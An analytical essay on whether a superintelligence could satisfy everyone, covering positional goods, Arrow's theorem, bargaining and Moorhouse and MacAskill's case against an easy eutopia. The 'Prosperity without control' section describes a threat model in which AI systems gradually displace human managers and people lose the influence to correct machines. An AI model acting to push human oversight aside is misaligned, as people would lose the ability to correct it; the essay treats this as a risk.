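Many people seem to want more than others have. In 1998, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published a survey in which people at the Harvard School of Public Health chose between earning $50,000 where others earned $25,000 and earning $100,000 where others earned $200,000, with the same prices in both cases. About half chose the smaller income. Far fewer cared about rank when the choice was about holidays. The choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that making everyone richer would leave a good deal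 of dissatisfaction.

A machine could reduce the problem by creating more contests. Ten contests with ten top places each could give all 100 villagers a top place, if people want to excel at different things and nobody minds which contest is the most admired. The machine could also create a million artificial rivals for the father to beat, but that would not help if he wanted to beat his neighbour.

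For a hedonist, these conflicts matter only because they cause bad feelings, so a machine that could lift the loser's mood would solve the problem. On a desire theory, the loser would still be worse off for not getting what they wanted.

### Three people and one Christmas

Suppose the father, his daughter and his son want to spend Christmas together, and each would like to host. They ask the machine to do whatever most of them prefer.

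| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Father | Father's house | Daughter's house | Son's house |
| Daughter | Daughter's house | Son's house | Father's house |
| Son | Son's house | Father's house | Daughter's house |

The father and son both prefer the father's house to the daughter's. The father and daughter both prefer the daughter's house to the son's. The daughter and son both prefer the son's house to the father's. Whichever house the machine provides, two of the three would prefer a different one. The French mathematician Condorcet described cycles of this kind in 1785.

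If the machine holds a vote between two houses and then a vote between the winner and the third, the house that enters last always wins. The machine would therefore choose the result by choosing the order, even though it counted every vote honestly.

Three people can rank three options in 216 combinations, and 12 of these, or one in 18, produce a cycle. If people's rankings were random, cycles would become more common with more options, but rankings usually aren't random.

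The American economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty goes well beyond majority voting. He considered every rule that takes people's rankings of three or more options and turns them into a ranking for the group. It seems reasonable to ask that such a rule meet these conditions:

- It works for every combination of rankings people might have, and never produces a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
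- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- There is no one person whose preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions, so a superintelligence could not find one either.

But relaxing the theorem's assumptions can avoid this result. A rule may not need to handle every combination of preferences. If three people are choosing a room temperature and each prefers temperatures closer to their own favourite, majority voting produces no cycle. Arrow's rules also use only the order of people's preferences, not their strength. Suppose the machine can measure how much each person would enjoy each Christmas, on a common scale from 0 to 10. The father's house scores 9 with him, 5 with his daughter and 6 with his son, for a total of 20. The daughter's house scores 3, 7 and 5, and the son's scores 2, 6 and 7, so each totals 15.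 All three people rank the houses as before, but the father's house now wins because it has the highest total.

A superintelligence might be much better than people at measuring enjoyment. Its builders would still have to decide that adding up enjoyment is fair, and a son with very intense feelings might then get his way every year. Arrow's theorem means that a machine can't work out what a group wants from rankings alone, without some further standard that somebody has to choose. The theorem doesn't show that people can't live well together.

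### Abundance, bargains and separate communities

Many quarrels are over things that a capable machine could make plentiful. If a brother and sister both want the same cottage by the sea, the machine can build another. People can also take turns. If a family disagrees about which of three ways to spend Christmas, it can do a different one each year, and over three years everyone will get their first, second and third choice once.

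People can even bargain over moral questions. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives an example in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops dropping litter. Both think the world is better for it. Forethought expects superintelligence to make such deals much easier, because it could search for bargains that people would never have noticed and enforce contracts between parties who don't trust each other.

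People who can't agree on how to live could also live apart. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick argued that no single community would be best for everyone. His utopia was a framework in which people could start any community they liked, join any that would accept them, and leave. A believer and an atheist could then each live among people who agreed with them. But they would still be unhappy if they cared about what happened in each other's towns, and the children in both towns would not have chosen to live there. Someone would also have to stop one community from conquering the rest. So the framework removes many disagreements but needs shared rules, which people would have to agree on or accept from whoever was strong enough to impose them.

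Economic growth also differs from the kind of abundance that settles quarrels. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, the economist Philip Trammell accepts that richer countries are usually better places to live, but argues that we can infer little from this about which technological future to hope for. Of two possible futures for 2046, he thinks we should often hope for the one in which measured output has grown more slowly.

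Still, a world with plenty for everyone, honest bargaining and freedom to leave would satisfy a great many wants that now go unmet, even if it could not satisfy everyone who wants to be champion.

### How close such a world would come to the best

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask how much of humanity's potential a world like this would achieve. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. Humanity would reach that best future if things went better than in 99.99 per cent of the ways they could go. A eutopia is worth at least 0.9, and a "mostly-great" future at least 0.5.

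On this scale, a future is worth 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a gamble with equal chances of the best feasible future and extinction soon. The question is then what share of the futures in which humanity survives would be mostly great without a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcome.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case is a future they call "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond, all wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they belong to many different cultures. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and artificial minds suffer very little. Most people would probably be delighted with this future. On a view the two call "easygoing liberalism", it is at least mostly great because people in it get to live the lives they want.

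Moorhouse and MacAskill think a contented society could easily fall far short of how good it could be. For most of history, people lived with slavery, the subjugation of women and brutal punishments, and often even the victims did not see that these were wrong. Today's farms make tens of billions of animals miserable every year, and most people hardly think about it. A contented society could be making a mistake just as large. The table gives some of the essay's examples, arranged to show that avoiding one mistake can lead to another.

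| What a society has to decide | A mistake, on some moral views | A mistake, on others |
|---|---|---|
| How many people there should be | It stays near one star and leaves billions of galaxies empty | It creates vast numbers of short lives that are only slightly happy |
| What rights digital minds have | People own them like any other software | They get votes, soon outnumber humans and run everything |
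| What makes a life good | It fills the future with blissful minds that know and do nothing | It spends on busy, cultured lives what could have produced far more bliss |
| Who owns the rest of space | Whoever gets there first takes it | Everyone gets an equal share, and many waste theirs |
| What people may do | It permits some suffering for the sake of freedom | It bans the most valuable experiences as unnatural |

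Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that there is often no safe choice that would be acceptable under most reasonable moral views. They don't claim to know the right answers.

### Value as a product

If a future's value is the product of factors such as happiness, freedom and variety, rather than their sum, a single flaw could ruin it. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to a person who has good friends, enough money and an interesting job, but also severe depression. Her life may be much closer in quality to an average life than to the best ones.

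The following figures illustrate the idea and are not their estimates. Suppose each factor is independent of the others and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Number of factors | Average value of the future | Chance that it exceeds half the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 15% |
| 3 | 0.13 | 3% |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.08% |

If value were the average of the factors, the chance would stay at 50 per cent however many there were.

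The figures in Moorhouse and MacAskill's own toy model are consistent with five factors. The best feasible future scores about 0.48, and a future better than three-quarters of the others scores only 0.034. Because they measure futures against the best feasible one, a mostly-great future needs only half the best feasible score, or 0.24. Only about 1.5 per cent of futures reach that, though this is about twenty times as many as exceed half the theoretical maximum.

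The results also depend heavily on the model's assumptions. If the three factors always rose and fell together, the chance of exceeding half would be 21 per cent instead of 3. This is quite likely to be nearer the truth, since a society wise enough to get freedom right would probably do better than average on the treatment of digital minds. If each factor fell between 0.8 and 1, every future would exceed half, because 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is 0.512. The model explains well how a pleasant future could lose most of its value, but it is not evidence that ours will.

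### Fussy and easygoing views

Moorhouse and MacAskill also make a more general argument without the toy model. They sort moral views by how the value of the future grows with the resources people use. A view is "fussy" if only a narrow range of futures are mostly great by its standards, and "easygoing" if many are.

The simplest fussy view is that twice as many flourishing worlds are twice as good. The part of the universe that people could ever affect contains about 20 billion galaxies, so on this view an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of what was possible. The best experiences may also be many times better than ordinary good ones, as people who have been very much in love sometimes report. If so, filling every galaxy would not be enough, and a civilisation would also have to find the very best use of its resources and devote most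 of them to it.

The natural way to make a view of value more easygoing is to set an upper limit on value, so that extra galaxies add very little after a certain point. But if the limit applies to the whole universe, which may contain countless other civilisations, humanity's contribution covers only a tiny stretch of the value curve. Any smooth curve is almost straight over a tiny stretch, so each galaxy humanity adds is worth about as much as the last, and the view is nearly the same as the fussy one.

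The limit could instead apply only to the difference humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider two ways such a view could combine good and bad things. If it limits each separately, a vast civilisation easily reaches the ceiling for good things, but even a tiny share of bad things could add up to a solar system of misery and cancel much of the good. If it subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit, the view is easygoing but has an odd consequence. If a million galaxies of happiness were cancelled out by a million galaxies of equal misery, adding common-sense utopia around one more star would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly-great one.

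An easygoing liberal can reasonably reply that nobody in common-sense utopia is worse off because distant galaxies are empty, and that people who never exist have no complaint. Many philosophers disagree because they think creating more happy lives makes the world better. But people who hope a superintelligence will make people happy aren't usually hoping for it to fill 20 billion galaxies with happy people.

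Digital minds are a harder case for the liberal, because they would exist and have wants. If a society owned them and kept them from lives they would have preferred, it would fail by the liberal's own standard, even if they suffered very little. It might also design them to want nothing better. Easygoing liberals therefore need some view about which wants people may create in others, and holding one would make their liberalism less easygoing.

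### The gamble on extinction

If common-sense utopia falls below the mostly-great threshold of 0.5, we should prefer a 60 per cent chance of eutopia, with extinction otherwise, to a guarantee of common-sense utopia. This conclusion is uncomfortable, but it follows because eutopia is worth at least 0.9, which makes the gamble worth at least 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54. If value grows in proportion to resources, even a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future would be worth more than the guarantee, because common-sense utopia stays within one solar system.

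Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this isn't intuitive and that the second gamble can seem fanatical. They still conclude that the easygoing view is probably wrong, because the alternatives have serious problems too. But the intuition is also evidence. Anyone who refuses the 60 per cent gamble because its result would be worse values common-sense utopia above 0.54, which makes it mostly great by Moorhouse and MacAskill's own definition.

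A person might also refuse the gamble because it risks the lives of everyone now alive without their consent, however good the outcomes are. Moorhouse and MacAskill allow for this, since a view can rank outcomes without always requiring people to bring about the best one. So a refusal doesn't settle how valuable common-sense utopia is, but anyone using the numbers to guide policy should take the refusal seriously.

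They also consider what to do if we are unsure which moral view is right. In one of their examples, common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on an unlimited view and 0.8 on each of two limited ones. The plain average is about 0.53, just above the threshold. They reject plain averaging because it treats every view as having the same amount at stake between extinction and the best feasible future. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe was far larger than they had thought. With plain averaging, that discovery would have made the unlimited view count for almost nothing in choices on a familiar scale, which seems absurd. Other methods give the unlimited view more weight, and they can give different answers on whether to play safe or take a risk for something better.

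The case against an easy eutopia is strong if value keeps growing with scale, and much weaker otherwise. It is also about missed opportunities, so a world that scores 0.01 could still be full of people who are happy every day.

### Whether people would find the way there

People may still hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet people have built many aeroplanes. Coherent extrapolated volition requires, to some extent, that most people would come to agree on what is good and want to bring it about, which Forethought finds unlikely.

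People widely agree that health, wealth and freedom are valuable, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of them, people will have to decide what to use them for. Values that support the same everyday choices may then lead to very different futures, which Scott Alexander compares to train lines that share a route before splitting. The abolition of slavery and the spread of democracy may not show a trend towards the truth, because people with modern values were always going to think that history had moved in the right direction. Much of that progress also came about because mistreated groups demanded it, which neither chickens nor digital minds designed never to complain could do.

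Superintelligent advisers could correct people's factual errors and find flaws in their reasoning, but Forethought doubts that people would always follow the advice. A man might buy his wife a birthday present even if he suspects that, after years of moral reflection, he would give the money to strangers instead. If there are moral truths, they may be so strange that many people would prefer not to learn them. If there are none, it is hard to see why people who began with different values and reflected in different ways should all come to hold the same values.

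Greater wealth might make people more generous, because extra possessions become less useful to them, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Forethought puts the total wealth of the world's billionaires at about $16 trillion. A 5 per cent return on that would be $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion, or 6 per cent of it. Very rich people may also have selfish wants that never run out, such as a wish to own more galaxies than a rival, so competition for positional goods could continue on a much larger scale.

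Forethought is more hopeful about trade. Suppose most people want common-sense utopia, while a minority wants as much happiness as possible across the universe. The majority could keep the Milky Way and the minority could have everything else. The minority would give up one galaxy in 20 billion, and both groups would get nearly all they wanted. Some resources could serve two ideals at once. For example, people who value only bliss and people who value wisdom might agree to create minds that are both blissful and wise.

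Such deals are hardest between people who want similar things on an unlimited scale. Two people who each want the universe devoted to worship, but of different gods, have little to offer each other. Bargaining also allows threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to torture a great many of them unless he pays her. If she carries out even a few such threats, the result could be worse than having no deals at all, especially on views that give suffering extra weight.

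MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. According to Forethought, arguments like these raised his estimate to about 10 per cent, and closer analysis then lowered it slightly, to between 5 and 10 per cent. These figures are rough personal judgements, but they show that someone can think eutopia is hard to reach and still think that people's efforts to reach it make a large difference.

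### Prosperity without control

In 2026, some writers, including the journalist Kelsey Piper, asked whether a safe and prosperous future would be worth wanting if people no longer ran it. In her essay for *The Argument*, "What happens if we build it and nobody dies?", Piper imagines that AI goes well and makes the world a hundred or even a thousand times richer. She fears that even then "there is not all that much that most of us can look forward to", and argues that people should be able to build a world they are eager to live in.

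The essay annoyed the writer Richard Hanania (2026), who replied in *Humans Were Never in Control: Stop demanding the impossible*. The claim in his title has some merit. One voter among millions has almost no influence, and nobody planned the Industrial Revolution or asked the weavers whether they wanted it. Hardly anyone would ever have been happy if happiness depended on controlling the course of history.

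But people could lose a kind of influence they have had. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers, so the powerful have usually had some reason to keep others reasonably content. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay adapted from a Harvard lecture and written in a personal capacity, describes how that could change. If AI systems run a company better than people can, its managers will be under pressure to stop interfering. If this happens across the economy, markets may come to serve machines' demands as much as people's. Humans might then live very well if the machines valued them highly, or a few people might hold extraordinary power while everyone else had none. The loss Piper describes therefore matters even to people who don't value control for its own sake, because without influence they can't correct a machine that has misunderstood what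 they want.

Some people building the technology share the worry. Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote in 2026 that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He wants all humans to have more agency in the future, and thinks this would probably require the whole industry to change course.

The philosopher Stephen Cave (2026), in *Principles for a New Utopianism*, agrees with Piper that avoiding catastrophe isn't enough and that people need to decide what they want from advanced AI. He wrote the essay for the DeepMind Institute, which publishes work on the subject by Google's AI laboratory and invited authors. With the upheavals of the twentieth century in mind, Cave proposes a pragmatic utopianism of "humility and hope", in which AI helps create the conditions for people to flourish.

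Establishing good conditions is a more modest aim than delivering happiness. It suits a world in which people disagree, because peace, health and time to think are useful to believers and atheists alike. Moorhouse and MacAskill think good conditions would probably not be enough to reach a eutopia, because somebody would still have to aim at it. But they also warn against a generation permanently fixing its unexamined values in place, which utopians are less likely to do if they expect to be wrong about something.

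### Who would decide

Nobody has settled who would choose among these futures. By default, the choice would fall to the few companies able to build a superintelligence and to any governments able to command those companies. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (*Noema* magazine, 2025), O'Sullivan criticises technology leaders for presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe from it. Whatever its intentions, a small group is less likely than a large one to include people whose moral views turn out to be right, and it has less need to bargain with those who disagree.

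A worldwide vote would spread the power more widely, but a majority might ban things that matter little to its members and a great deal to a minority. People might also vote to show loyalty to their own side. The result could be quite different if people voted on what they think is right rather than on what they want for themselves. If digital minds could vote, anyone able to copy them could win any election.

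Negotiation would protect minorities better, and Forethought points out that the result could depend on when people negotiate. People who are not yet rich might be satisfied with a comfortable share of the new wealth and leave the distant galaxies to those who care about them. Once everyone was enormously rich, they might want galaxies too, which would make a deal harder to reach. That is a reason to negotiate early, but an early deal would commit people before they had thought much about what they wanted, and might leave out minds that did not yet exist.

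The result would also depend on what each side could expect if the talks failed. A country that owns the machines could do very well without an agreement. The father has no shares in them, and nobody needs his work, so he would have to rely on his vote, for as long as it counted, and on the goodwill of the other parties.
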